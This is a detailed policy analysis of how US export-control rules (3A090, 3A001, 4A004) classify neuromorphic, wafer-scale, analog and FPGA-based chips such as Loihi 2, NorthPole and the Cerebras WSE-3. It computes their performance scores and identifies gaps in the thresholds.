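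The better score is 5.3, although the notes to 3A090 seem to support both figures. The notes require exporters to use the highest rate that the manufacturer claims, which points to the 20 petaops, but also to use the dense rate if a chip can process both dense and sparse matrices. Loihi 2 can process both, so the dense rate applies. Timcheck and colleagues explain that it can store every weight in a table, including zeros, or only the non-zero ones, and that it skips multiplications by zero automatically.

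A cautious exporter might still raise the TPP figure. The weights have at most 8 bits, but *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) confirms that messages can have up to 32, and TPP uses the bit length of the longer input. Intel notes that graded spikes typically use only 8 bits. If the chip kept the same speed with 32-bit spikes, its TPP would be 21.

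The neuron circuits can also multiply. Hala Point performs 240 trillion neuron operations per second, and counting each as one 24-bit MAC would add 10 to each chip's score. The synapses might also run faster with shorter weights, because a core can read more of them per byte, which is why Timcheck and colleagues used one-bit weights to measure peak speed. Still, a chip with a score of 31 would have to be about 50 times faster to reach 1,600.

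The choice between the two figures matters more for very large machines. The Next Platform estimates that 87 Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain. Their combined TPP would equal that of 33 H100s on the dense figure, or 880 on the advertised one, but neither total would bring the chips under 3A090. The neuron count overstates how closely the machines would match a brain, because Hala Point has room for only about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with 3,880 in the cortical microcircuit. Intel says the machine "is not intended for neuroscience modeling".

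### Twelve dies in one package

A chip's classification can change if a manufacturer puts several dies in one package and sells it as a single integrated circuit. Combining identical dies raises TPP and die area in proportion, so PD stays the same. With Intel's advertised figure, Loihi 2 already has a PD in the controlled range, so a package with enough dies to reach a TPP of 1,600 would be controlled.

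A package of eleven dies would have a TPP of 1,528 and stay outside 3A090. A package of twelve would have a TPP of 1,667 and a die area of 372 square millimetres, and would fall under 3A090.b if the manufacturer designed or marketed it for data centres. A package of 35 would have a TPP of 4,861, enough to fall under 3A090.a. The same dies in separate packages on one circuit board would remain uncontrolled, although a program might run at about the same speed.

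This example depends on the 20-petaops figure. With the dense figure, twelve dies have a TPP of 63. Because their PD is only 0.17, the package would be covered only if its TPP reached 4,800, which would take 910 dies.

Whether the twelve-die package is controlled also depends on the die area. Scholze and colleagues list 60 square millimetres for Loihi 2, but Intel gives 60 for the first Loihi and 31 for Loihi 2, and Intel's figure is more likely to be right. At 60 square millimetres per die, the package would have a PD of 2.3 and would not be controlled. A manufacturer could then use up to 17 dies without reaching the next TPP threshold, 2,400.

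A foundry could also overestimate the number of transistors in such a package. Twelve Loihi 2 dies, with 2.3 billion transistors each, have 27.6 billion in total, just below the foundry limit of 30 billion. But an estimate from their combined area of 372 square millimetres reaches 30 billion if the process can fit 81 million transistors in a square millimetre. Loihi 2 averages 74 million, and designs seldom use all the density a process allows, so the foundry might well have to count from the design file instead.

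### NorthPole

Of the chips considered here, IBM's NorthPole comes closest to being controlled. It runs conventional neural networks, and Scholze and colleagues list it among platforms for 8-bit AI work, at 200 TOPS and 74 watts. That gives a TPP of 200 × 8 = 1,600, which equals the lowest threshold. The 200 looks like a rounded figure, so an exporter would need the precise one to know whether the chip reaches the threshold.

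If NorthPole does reach a TPP of 1,600, its classification depends on die area. Its 12-nanometre process makes non-planar transistors, so the whole die counts in the PD calculation. If the die is 270 square millimetres or smaller, the PD would be at least 5.92 and the chip would fall under 3A090.a. If the die is larger than that but no more than 500 square millimetres, the chip would fall under 3A090.b. Above 500 square millimetres, it would fall outside 3A090.

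NorthPole's 192 megabytes of memory suggest a large die. Intel's first Loihi, made with a 14-nanometre process, had 33 megabytes on 60 square millimetres. At the same ratio, NorthPole would need 350 square millimetres, plus a good deal more for its far more powerful arithmetic units. If the die were 800 square millimetres, for instance, the PD would be 2.0. The chip would then meet neither branch of 3A090.b, since one requires a TPP of at least 2,400 and the other a PD of at least 3.2.

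Such an escape would be narrow. A version 50% faster would have a TPP of 2,400, and no ordinary single die could be large enough to keep it out of 3A090.b. The exemption for chips outside data centres would not help much either, because IBM's test system was a server holding 16 NorthPole cards.

### TrueNorth, Darwin3 and older processes

TrueNorth, an earlier IBM chip, is the clearest case of a design that only adds. It has about a million neurons and 256 million synapses and uses binary spikes, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Introduces 2nd Gen Neuromorphic Research Chip*. *Darwin3* (2023) lists its weights as one bit long. Its synapses score zero on the strict reading. On the broad reading, if every synapse delivered 1,000 spikes per second, far more than most real neurons fire, the chip would perform 256 billion one-bit MACs per second and have a TPP of 0.5. It could be 3,000 times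 faster and still be below 1,600.

Darwin3 is a Chinese chip with weights of up to 16 bits and a die of about 359 square millimetres. Its designers used GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre planar process, the same type as for SpiNNaker2, so SpiNNaker2's MAC density can be used for a rough upper estimate of Darwin3's TPP. A die of Darwin3's size filled with MAC arrays at that density, running at 400 MHz, the top of Darwin3's usual range, would have a TPP of about 220. To reach 1,600 with 16-bit weights, the chip would have to update 125,000 synapses in every clock cycle.

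A Chinese laboratory may therefore be able to build a large spiking machine without importing any chip that 3A090 covers. GlobalFoundries is not a Chinese company, so Darwin3 did depend on a foreign foundry. But a planar 22-nanometre process avoids the presumption for foundries. Chinese foundries have planar processes of their own, and the million-core SpiNNaker machine shows that even 130 nanometres can be enough. (Other US rules, such as those on particular companies or on chip-making equipment, could still get in the way.)

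Older processes generally fit fewer neurons on a chip of the same size. Scholze and colleagues report that the first SpiNNaker chip holds 16,000 neurons and SpiNNaker2 holds 150,000, each on a die of 102 square millimetres. Loihi 2 holds about a million on less than a third of that area, which is about 23 times as many per square millimetre as SpiNNaker2. Part of the gap comes from Loihi 2's specialised circuits, which take up less area than general-purpose cores running software but support fewer kinds of model. A laboratory limited to planar transistors would probably need more silicon and more power for the same network, but neither affects whether its chips are controlled.

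### Scores compared

The table uses the broad reading for chips with binary spikes, so it gives their higher scores.

| Chip | Process | Die area (mm²) | Peak rate | TPP | PD | Under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 130 nm, planar | 102 | 0.006 TOPS at 32 bits (upper estimate) | 0.2 | undefined | outside |
| TrueNorth | not needed at this TPP | 430 | 0.5 TOPS at 1 bit (assumes 1,000 spikes per second) | 0.5 | not needed | outside |
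| Loihi 2, dense rate | Intel 4, non-planar | 31 | 0.66 TOPS at 8 bits | 5.3 | 0.17 | outside |
| Loihi 2, advertised rate | Intel 4, non-planar | 31 | 17.4 TOPS at 8 bits | 139 | 4.5 | outside |
| SpiNNaker2 | 22 nm, planar | 102 | 5.8 TOPS at 8 bits, plus ARM cores | 50 | undefined | outside |
| Darwin3 | 22 nm, planar | 359 | 27 TOPS at 8 bits (upper estimate) | below 220 | undefined | outside |
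| NorthPole | 12 nm, non-planar | over 500 (assumed) | 200 TOPS at 8 bits | 1,600 | below 3.2 | outside, narrowly |

The lower tier, 3A991.p, covers any otherwise unlisted chip that performs at least 8 TOPS or can transfer at least 150 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. NorthPole easily meets the performance threshold. SpiNNaker2 meets neither, with about 6 TOPS including its ARM cores and about 9 gigabytes per second in total across its six links to other chips. Loihi 2 meets the performance threshold at its advertised rate but not at its dense rate, so Intel's choice of headline number could affect how a customer classifies the chip.

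No successor to Loihi 2 has a specification firm enough to score, though unconfirmed reports of a "Loihi 3" circulate online. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in December 2026 that he wanted to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new chip architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one. Tan cited the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts as a comparison.

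If Loihi 2 were enlarged to 858 square millimetres, the maximum for an ordinary die, its TPP would be about 146 at the dense rate. At the advertised rate, its TPP would be about 3,800 and its PD would still be 4.5, which would put a data-centre version in 3A090.b. A designer who wanted to sell such a chip abroad would therefore have good reason to publish a dense rate.

### Do compute thresholds apply?

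Kashif and colleagues call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic chips, a stronger claim than the warning that such thresholds may miss them. They argue that regulators treat the number of operations as a sign of how capable, and so how risky, a system is. A neuromorphic chip computes only when a spike arrives, and its energy use depends on the number of spikes rather than on a clock. It can complete a task with few conventional operations, so in their view a limit based on operations is a poor measure of what the chip can do.

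A network with mostly silent neurons performs fewer operations, which is relevant to a limit on the operations a developer actually uses, such as the EU's training threshold. But the export score depends on a chip's peak rate, which does not fall when neurons are silent. All the chips in the table can be scored, though some only roughly. TrueNorth is the hardest to score, but it is so far below the export threshold that the uncertainty does not affect its classification.

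NorthPole is an odd choice of example because it has a published rate of 200 TOPS and the test used an ordinary language model with 3 billion parameters. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) with that model takes roughly one MAC per parameter, or 6 billion operations, on either NorthPole or the H100. Kashif and colleagues nevertheless treat NorthPole as event-driven, report no equivalent in conventional operations, and estimate from "synaptic events" that it needs about a hundredth as many operations as the H100.

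The 16-card NorthPole server produced 28,356 tokens per second, or about 170 trillion operations per second. The H100 produced 406 tokens per second, or about 2.4 trillion operations, a quarter of one per cent of its 16-bit peak. NorthPole therefore did about 70 times as much arithmetic per second at nearly the same power (672 watts for the cards against 700 for the GPU). Most of its advantage in this test came from keeping its arithmetic units busier. That is a strength of placing memory beside the processors, though running a single request put the H100 at a disadvantage.

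The comparison reveals a different gap in the rule: a buyer could get more peak arithmetic, as measured by TPP, from a server of uncontrolled chips than from one controlled chip. Sixteen NorthPole chips have a combined TPP of 25,600, 1.6 times that of the H100. The H100 is in the strictest category, but the NorthPole server is outside 3A090 if each die is larger than 500 square millimetres. The thresholds do apply to NorthPole, but the server can fall outside them because BIS scores each chip separately and lowers the PD of chips with a lot of memory on the die.

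The weaker claim, that the rule may miss neuromorphic chips, has much stronger support. All seven entries in the table fall outside the rule, and most score far below its thresholds. Whether that is a failure depends on what BIS wants to catch. A chip with a TPP of 5 contributes little to large-scale AI unless a buyer has thousands of them. SpiNNaker2 scores about 240 times as high as its predecessor, mostly because its designers added hardware for conventional AI. If other designers do the same, their chips will move towards the thresholds.

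Kashif and colleagues propose that regulators require makers of small accelerators to publish the energy a chip uses to produce one output on a standard benchmark. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and 10 to 30 millijoules for GPUs of similar accuracy. This figure would help buyers who need long battery life. As an export test, it would rank Loihi 2 thousands of times above a GPU, but the energy a chip uses to classify digits is almost no guide to whether anyone could train a large model on it.

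## Wafer-scale, analog and reprogrammable machines under the rule

A spiking machine made of many small chips can stay below the export thresholds because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores each chip separately. A machine that fills a wafer loses this advantage, since the whole wafer can count as one integrated circuit. Cerebras's processor and the earlier BrainScaleS machine both fill a wafer, but because their circuits differ, Cerebras's processor scores far above the strictest threshold and BrainScaleS scores close to zero.

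### Cerebras

The WSE-3 is a square of silicon 21.5 centimetres on a side, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory. Cerebras (2024) advertised a peak of 125 petaflops at launch, or 125,000 trillion floating-point operations per second. The operations use 16-bit numbers, so the advertised rate gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 125,000 × 16 = 2 million. Dividing by the wafer's area of 46,225 square millimetres gives a performance density (PD) of 43.

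The advertised rate assumes that the chip can skip zeros. BIS counts only the dense rate, which Cerebras has not disclosed, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). One estimate of it uses the WSE-3 Turbo, a 2026 version with the same number of cores and transistors and about twice the clock speed. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* puts the Turbo at 250 petaflops sparse and 25 dense. At the same ratio, the original WSE-3 would reach 12.5 petaflops dense.

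Counting circuits gives a higher figure. Glenn Lockwood, whose website catalogues supercomputer hardware, says each core can process eight 16-bit numbers at once. If every core completed eight multiply-accumulates (MACs) per cycle at 1.4 GHz, the original's approximate clock speed, the wafer would reach about 20 petaflops.

| Chip | Basis | Petaflops at 16 bits | TPP | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-3 | advertised, sparse | 125 | 2,000,000 | 43 |
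| WSE-3 | dense, estimated from the cores | 20 | 323,000 | 7.0 |
| WSE-3 | dense, estimated from the Turbo | 12.5 | 200,000 | 4.3 |
| WSE-3 Turbo | advertised, sparse | 250 | 4,000,000 | 87 |
| WSE-3 Turbo | dense | 25 | 400,000 | 8.7 |

The two dense estimates for the WSE-3 lie on opposite sides of the 5.92 density threshold, but the chip's TPP is so far above 4,800 that the difference doesn't matter. To fall outside 3A090.a, the WSE-3 would need a dense rate less than 1/400 of the advertised rate. At a TPP of exactly 4,800, a wafer this size would have a PD of only 0.1.

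The dense rate matters more under the November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which applies above 12 million TPP. Cerebras's CS-4 system holds three Turbo wafers (ServeTheHome, *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System*, 2026). One CS-4 has a TPP of exactly 12 million at the advertised rate, so a second would take a data centre over the limit, whereas an operator could rent out ten at the dense rate without exceeding it.

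Cerebras's own filings confirm that it needs export licences. In the prospectus for its May 2026 share offering, Cerebras (2026) reports that it has obtained them for the CS-2, the CS-3 (which contains the WSE-3) and the then-unreleased CS-4. The buyers are the AI company G42 and the university MBZUAI, both in the United Arab Emirates. The licences require Cerebras and the buyer to prevent diversion of the machines, and BIS can revoke them for non-compliance even after Cerebras has built the hardware. An earlier filing mentioned only a licence for the CS-2, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*. Since 3A090 has no exemption for neuroscience, a laboratory in the Emirates that wanted a WSE-3 to simulate a cortex would need a licence too.

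Filling a wafer could also bring a modest spiking design under control. At its dense rate, Loihi 2 has a TPP of 5.3 on 31 square millimetres. If Intel covered a wafer the size of the WSE-3 with the same circuits and connected them as a single chip, the TPP would be about 7,900, enough for 3A090.a. SpiNNaker2's circuits would score nearly 23,000. (The eCFR also requires exporters to evaluate ordinary uncut wafers against the list. Presumably they would score each die on its own, because nothing connects it to its neighbours.)

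### How an analog neuron works

BrainScaleS replaces the arithmetic with physics. In an analog neuron, a capacitor holds the membrane voltage u as an actual voltage. Charge leaks away through a resistor, and the synapses feed current onto the same wire. Currents that meet on a wire add up without any adder, and the capacitor's voltage changes in proportion to their sum. For a capacitor of size C and a resistor of size R, this gives:

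C · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) / R + I(t)

Multiplying both sides by R gives the equation of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, with τ = R · C. A comparator, which detects which of two voltages is higher, emits a spike when u passes the threshold, and a switch then resets the capacitor. Each synapse has a small current source. The stored weight sets its strength, and an arriving spike turns it on briefly. The circuit has no time steps and performs no MACs to update the neuron.

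The components also determine the speed. With a resistance of 500,000 ohms and a capacitance of 2 trillionths of a farad, τ is one microsecond, a ten-thousandth of the 10 milliseconds typical of a biological neuron. If the designers shorten every other delay by the same factor, the network runs 10,000 times faster than biology. BrainScaleS works on this principle. To match this speed, a digital simulator with steps of 0.1 milliseconds of biological time would have to update each neuron 100 million times per second, or make 10 trillion updates per second for 100,000 neurons.

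Transistors in analog circuits vary slightly, so two neurons with identical settings behave a little differently. Users also cannot load a new neuron equation as they can on SpiNNaker2. But these drawbacks may matter less than speed to a laboratory that wants to run the same modest network thousands of times, for instance to study slow learning.

### Scoring BrainScaleS

An analog neuron is not one of the "digital processing units" that 3A090 requires, but the first BrainScaleS wafer also contains digital circuits that store settings and route spikes. A router may or may not count as a processing unit, but it performs no MACs, so it adds nothing to the TPP. The FPGAs that carry spikes off the wafer are separate chips, and exporters classify them separately.

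The newer BrainScaleS-2 chip also has small digital processors that can adjust the synapses while a network is running. They fit the description in the entry but are much too slow to reach its performance threshold. Two processors that each completed 128 8-bit MACs per cycle at 250 MHz would give the chip a TPP of about 1.

The circuits that read out the voltages could fall under a different entry, 3A001.a.14 in the eCFR, which covers chips that convert analog signals to digital ones above certain speeds and then store or process the results. At a resolution of 8 or 9 bits, the limit is 1.3 billion samples per second. Under a technical note, only the fastest channel counts, unless the chip interleaves its converters so that they take turns sampling. A chip with 1,000 separate converters, each taking 10 million samples per second, is therefore far below the limit, although the converters together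 take 10 billion.

### Matrix multiplication without digital arithmetic

BrainScaleS-2 has a second mode, in which its synapses multiply matrices for conventional AI networks. The chip represents each input number by the length of a pulse, and the synapse's weight sets the current. Current multiplied by time is charge, so the charge that reaches the neuron is the product of input and weight. The neuron's capacitor collects the charge from a column of synapses, and a converter reads the total.

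Memristor arrays do something similar. A memristor's resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store a weight. Applying a voltage to it produces a current equal to the voltage times the memristor's conductance (the inverse of its resistance). The wire at the bottom of each column adds up the currents from that column's memristors.

Both devices compute D = A × B + C, the operation that TPP counts. For a research chip, the legal question has little practical importance. A synapse array with 100,000 synapses that completed one matrix multiplication per microsecond would add only 1.6 to the TPP at 8 bits. But a hypothetical commercial chip with 100 memristor arrays of 1,000 rows by 1,000 columns, all used every 100 nanoseconds, would perform 1,000 trillion MACs per second. With 8-bit inputs, its TPP would be 16,000, slightly more than an H100's.

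The rule leaves unclear whether analog computation counts toward a chip's TPP. The entry requires at least one digital processing unit, but the note on TPP requires exporters to add up "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". On a literal reading, a memristor chip with a single small digital controller meets the description, and the exporter must include the analog arrays in the total. The entry's list of covered chips also includes in-memory processors, some of which are analog. On a narrower reading, the note covers only the digital units mentioned in the entry, and the chip's TPP is close to zero.

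Under the literal reading, a tiny controller could raise a chip's TPP from zero to 16,000, which is an odd result. But nearly every useful analog chip has such a controller, so in practice this reading would cover analog AI chips. The rule's history supports the narrower reading.

### What the 2022 rule covered

The first version of 3A090, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), explicitly covered analog chips. One clause applied to "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computational units and set their score at trillions of operations per second multiplied by 8, presumably because an analog signal has no bit length. The threshold score was 4,800. In a technical note, examples of computational units included artificial neurons, spiking units and units that use memristors or light.

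Under the note, a unit also performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated an output from N inputs, and every adjustable weight counted as an input. A spike and a weight therefore counted as two inputs and three operations, even in a circuit that could only add, so exporters of digital spiking chips did not have to decide whether an addition counted as a MAC.

The hypothetical memristor chip's score would have depended on what counts as a unit. If each memristor is a unit, it performs three operations per use, and the chip scores 24,000. If each column is a unit, it performs 3,999 operations on its 1,000 inputs and 1,000 weights, and the chip scores about 32,000. Both scores would have been far above the threshold.

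Analog neurons are harder to score under this formula because their voltages change continuously, not in discrete updates. One could count each spike as an update. Suppose a wafer has 100,000 neurons with 200 synapses each, and each neuron can fire at most a million times per second. Each spike then counts as 799 operations, and the wafer's score is about 640. Even the rule that named spiking units would probably not have restricted a machine like this.

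The 2022 version also applied only to chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and excluding volatile memory. Most neuromorphic chips could not meet this condition; SpiNNaker2's links, for example, carry about 9 gigabytes per second.

The WSE-3 would also have been exempt if the 2022 version had still been in force at its launch. Lockwood gives the bandwidth of its external links as 150 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 300 in total. That version tested the bandwidth between chips, and the WSE-3, though the largest chip on the market, needs less of it because its cores communicate mostly within the wafer. The WSE-3 Turbo, whose links are twice as fast, would have reached exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

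The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the analog clause and the transfer-rate condition in October 2023. Commenters had complained that the performance calculation was unclear, and one asked whether "bit-manipulation operations" could cover any kind of data processing. BIS responded by replacing five technical notes with four and introducing total processing performance (TPP), which it called an objective measure. In the same document, BIS said it was keeping the transfer-rate condition, but the August 2026 text of the entry does not include it.

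The simplification gave GPU exporters a formula they could apply quickly. It also removed the only wording that clearly covered analog AI chips, which BIS may not have intended. The change had little effect on analog brain simulators, because the old rule would hardly have covered them.

### FPGAs

DeepSouth, a neural simulator at Western Sydney University in Australia, uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). Its designers can load circuits for one type of neuron and later replace them with circuits for another. The chips' export classification does not change with the circuits, because BIS asks for the highest theoretically possible rate and a buyer can always load different circuits.

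An FPGA consists mainly of small configurable logic blocks and the wires between them. Manufacturers also build in thousands of multipliers, because multipliers made from the logic blocks take up much more space. These built-in multipliers supply most of an ordinary FPGA's TPP. If a chip has 10,000 of them, each able to multiply an 18-bit number by a 27-bit one and add the result 800 million times per second, it can perform 8 trillion of these operations per second, and its TPP is 2 × 8 × 27 = 432. The TPP would still be 432 if the chip ran a neural circuit that only adds spikes, which might use none of the multipliers.

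How much to add for the general logic is less clear. A user could turn it into extra multipliers, perhaps 25,000 of them at 8 bits and 500 MHz, which would raise the TPP by 200. In 2023 a commenter pointed out that programmable chips have no inherent calculating ability and asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a practical manual, or for a measure borrowed from the existing FPGA entries. BIS considered a guide but decided it was better to simplify the text. The simplified text does not explain how to count multipliers that a user might build. At 632, the imaginary chip is still far below 1,600, but the question could matter for FPGAs that include large arrays of AI processors.

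The FPGA entry that the commenter had in mind, 3A001.a.7, is based on input and output capacity, not arithmetic performance. It covers an FPGA with more than 700 digital input and output connections, or one whose high-speed serial links can together send at least 500 gigabits per second in one direction. An exporter multiplies the peak speed of one link by the number of links, so 32 links at 16 gigabits per second total 512 and meet the test.

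A large neural simulator needs FPGAs that can exchange spikes quickly, which often means many fast links. A Chinese laboratory copying DeepSouth might find that its FPGAs have too little arithmetic performance to fall under 3A090 but enough bandwidth to fall under 3A001.a.7. BIS controls chips in that entry for national-security reasons, and exports to China normally need a licence. The laboratory could choose FPGAs with slower links, which would reduce speed, or use more of them. If an FPGA in 3A001 also reaches the 3A090 thresholds, the exporter classifies it under 3A001.z, and the stricter advanced-computing rules also apply.

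### Chips designed for simulation

A team designing its own chip for brain simulation has even more control over its score. Suppose a chip simulates a million neurons in real time, in 0.1-millisecond steps, with one multiplication per neuron per step. It needs 10 billion multiplications per second. If the chip has 1,000 cores, each with one 16-bit MAC unit at 1 GHz, its peak rate is 100 times what it needs, but its TPP is still only 32. On a non-planar die of 400 square millimetres, its PD is 0.08.

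The designers could change the chip in many ways and still run the same simulation at the same speed. The table assumes that they market every version for data centres.

| Version of the chip | Die area (mm²) | TPP | PD | Under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 400 | 32 | 0.08 | outside |
| Shifts and additions in place of multipliers | 400 | 0 | 0 | outside |
| 64 MAC units per core, for AI | 400 | 2,048 | 5.1 | 3A090.b |
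| 64 MAC units per core, with more memory on the die | 700 | 2,048 | 2.9 | outside |
| 64 MAC units per core, with some memory moved to a separate die | 300 | 2,048 | 6.8 | 3A090.a |
| Basic design repeated 115 times across a wafer | 46,000 | 3,680 | 0.08 | outside |
| The same wafer with 32-bit multipliers | 46,000 | 7,360 | 0.16 | 3A090.a |

Designers can easily remove the multipliers if they accept a limited choice of time constants. A computer can divide a binary number by 128 by shifting its digits seven places, so if a neuron loses 1/128 of its distance from rest at each step, the chip needs only a shift and a subtraction. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, this gives a time constant τ of 12.8 milliseconds. Other powers of two give values such as 6.4 or 25.6 milliseconds. A neuroscientist who wants 10 milliseconds can get close by combining two or more shifts.

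Adding MAC arrays has the largest effect. The simulation might never use them, but, as on SpiNNaker2, they would let the owner run conventional AI networks on the same machine. Once the arrays raise the TPP above 1,600, the position of the memory determines the classification. That position would affect the speed of a real simulation but does not change the chip's peak arithmetic.

Precision matters most on the wafer, where doubling the bit length is enough to push TPP past the 4,800 threshold. Designers sometimes want 32-bit numbers because rounding errors can build up over millions of time steps. They could keep 32-bit numbers and still halve the TPP by halving the number of multipliers, since the simulation uses only a small fraction of peak performance.

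Dividing the wafer into separate packages would also work, but spikes would then travel between packages over slower links. The single-die versions in the table, all with a TPP below 4,800, would stay outside 3A090 if they were neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

Entry 3A001.a.10 also applies to custom chips whose function the manufacturer does not know, if they have more than 1,500 terminals, run above 3 GHz or contain very fast logic gates. A large simulation chip could easily have that many terminals, so a laboratory that keeps its design confidential may still need to tell the manufacturer what the chip is for.

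## Older controls on neural computers and supercomputers

A spiking machine can have a total processing performance (TPP) of zero and still need an export licence. Entry 4A004 of the Commerce Control List covers computers that imitate neurons, regardless of their performance. The list also has two performance measures for whole computers, but both count high-precision arithmetic, which spiking machines hardly use.

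### What counts as a neural computer

Entry 4A004 covers "neural computers" in paragraph b, along with their "specially designed" components and circuit boards. A chip can therefore fall under the entry before anyone builds it into a machine.

A technical note in the eCFR defines neural computers in two parts. The first covers devices that "mimic the behavior of a neuron or a collection of neurons", which would include nearly every neuromorphic chip. The second part begins with "i.e.", so it clarifies the first, and a device must satisfy it too. It covers devices "distinguished by their hardware capability" to change "the weights and numbers of the interconnections" among many computing components, "based on previous data".

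The last phrase means that the device must learn, so its connections have to change in response to what it has processed. A chip that only uses weights loaded by its owner does not qualify, even if its layout resembles a brain.

"Weights and numbers" appears to require that a device can both change the strength of its connections and add or remove them. Neuroscientists call the second ability structural plasticity, and far fewer chips have it. The same note uses "or" for alternatives, as in "designed or modified", which suggests that "and" here does not mean either ability is enough.

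The words "hardware capability" matter most in practice, and the sensible reading is that the device needs circuits for learning that ordinary computers lack. Any laptop can train a neural network in software and delete connections along the way. If software were enough, every GPU server would be a neural computer and would need a licence for China regardless of its TPP, which would make the thresholds in 3A090 largely pointless.

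### Four machines under the definition

BrainScaleS-2 fits the definition best. Each of its analog synapses records how closely in time the two neurons it connects spike, and the chip's digital processors use these records to change the weights. Each synapse also stores a label for the neuron it receives spikes from. The processors can rewrite these labels to replace one connection with another, so a neuron can gain or lose inputs even though the number of synapse circuits is fixed. The chip's analog neurons do not rule it out, because the definition refers to "computational devices" in general.

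Loihi 2 is harder to classify. Its cores have learning circuits that adjust weights according to recent spikes, using a rule the user supplies. This meets every part of the definition except perhaps the reference to "numbers" of connections. The user's software sets up a table of connections before the run, and learning then changes their weights. A connection whose weight falls to zero has no further effect, so the number of working connections has arguably dropped. An exporter could reply that the connection is still in the table and that learning may revive it. Many users never switch the learning circuits on, but that doesn't affect the classification, because the definition concerns what the hardware can do.

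SpiNNaker2 implements learning in software. Programs on its ARM cores can change weights and add or delete entries in the synapse table, which makes the chip more flexible than Loihi 2, but ordinary microcontrollers contain similar cores. SpiNNaker2 also has special circuits for calculating exponentials, which many learning rules use. These circuits speed up the program but don't change any connections themselves, so the entry is better read as excluding the chip.

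NorthPole is clearly outside. It runs networks that someone has trained elsewhere, and nothing it processes alters their weights.

| Machine | Learning circuits | Can change the number of connections | Under 4A004.b |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 | yes | yes, by reassigning synapses | probably |
| Loihi 2 | yes | doubtful | possibly |
| SpiNNaker2 | no, learns in software | yes, in software | probably not |
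| NorthPole | no | no | no |

This order is almost the reverse of the one under 3A090. NorthPole comes closest to the advanced-computing thresholds but is the furthest from being a neural computer. BrainScaleS-2 is the strongest candidate for a neural computer, though its TPP is about 1.

Intel could avoid the doubt about Loihi 2 by selling an export version without learning circuits, and customers could train their networks on GPUs instead. Locking the circuits might not be enough, because a locked circuit is arguably still a "hardware capability". A note in the EU's November 2025 control list (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) exempts certain frequency changers (power supplies for motors) if a lock keeps them below the limits and, for example, only the original manufacturer can remove it. Entry 4A004 has no such note.

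Machines built from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) raise a similar question under the neighbouring paragraph, 4A004.a. It covers "systolic array computers", which its note defines as computers whose users can dynamically control the flow and modification of data at the level of logic gates. Engineers normally use the term for grids of processors that pass data to their neighbours, but the note's definition sounds much like a description of an FPGA. Whether an FPGA machine is covered depends largely on the word "dynamically". Users of a neural simulator such as DeepSouth normally load a circuit before a run and don't change it during the run, which is probably not dynamic control. A machine that rewired itself during a simulation would be more likely to meet the definition.

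### What the licence requirement means

The US controls neural computers for national-security reasons under "NS Column 2" of the Commerce Country Chart, a table with a row for each country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) explains, for another entry with the same control, that an exporter needs a licence if the destination has an X in that column.

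NS Column 2 generally requires a licence for exports to China but not to close partners such as Germany and Japan. NS Column 1 requires one for almost every country. Neural computers also have an anti-terrorism control, which affects few destinations.

Classification could decide whether a seller needs a licence to ship a Loihi 2 system to a university in China. The seller needs one if the system is a neural computer, which falls under 4A004. Otherwise, its chips are at most in the lower tier, 3A991.p, and most civilian buyers can receive them without a licence. The exception for shipments worth up to $5,000 does not extend to China, and GBS, the broader exception for shipments to friendly countries, is not available for 4A004.

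Under a note to 4A003, the entry for conventional digital computers, machines with a low "Adjusted Peak Performance" need no licence for most destinations. Spiking machines score very low on that measure, but it would be risky to rely on the note for a machine that 4A004 covers regardless of performance.

If a neural computer contains a chip that reaches the 3A090 thresholds, it moves to paragraph 4A004.z and the newer advanced-computing licence requirements also apply. The hypothetical package of twelve Loihi 2 dies could bring a machine into that paragraph if scored at Intel's advertised rate.

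### The chip entry that disappeared

The list used to have a companion entry for chips. In December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted all of entry 3A001 to correct errors from an earlier rule, and paragraph a.9 consisted only of the words "Neural network integrated circuits", with no definition or threshold. In the August 2026 text, paragraph a.9 is marked "[Reserved]".

On its face, the old wording covered NorthPole, TrueNorth and Loihi, along with the AI accelerator in an ordinary phone. These chips were controlled less strictly than neural computers because, although both were under NS Column 2, only the chips were eligible for the GBS exception.

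The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the paragraph's contents between those two dates, probably after March 2021. Its *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), a rule from that month, lists the 22 entries it revises, and 3A001 is not one of them.

The US may have made the change alone. Most national-security entries on the US list come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods and apply them through their own laws. Neither the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021) nor the EU's *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2024*, which covers the Wassenaar decisions of 2023, records a change to the neural-network chip entry, 3A001.a.9. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records that the EU added a cross-reference to 3A001.a.9. The EU normally marks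 a deleted paragraph "Not used" and would be unlikely to add a cross-reference to it, so the entry still seems to be in force in the EU.

If so, the United States has dropped a control that its partners keep, although BIS says the country is committed to controlling everything on the Wassenaar lists. A likely motive is that the old wording had become unworkable. Its four words identified a specialised product when few companies made neural-network chips, but they covered a large consumer trade once phones contained such chips. Since 2022, entry 3A090 has also let BIS control powerful neural processors without controlling weak ones.

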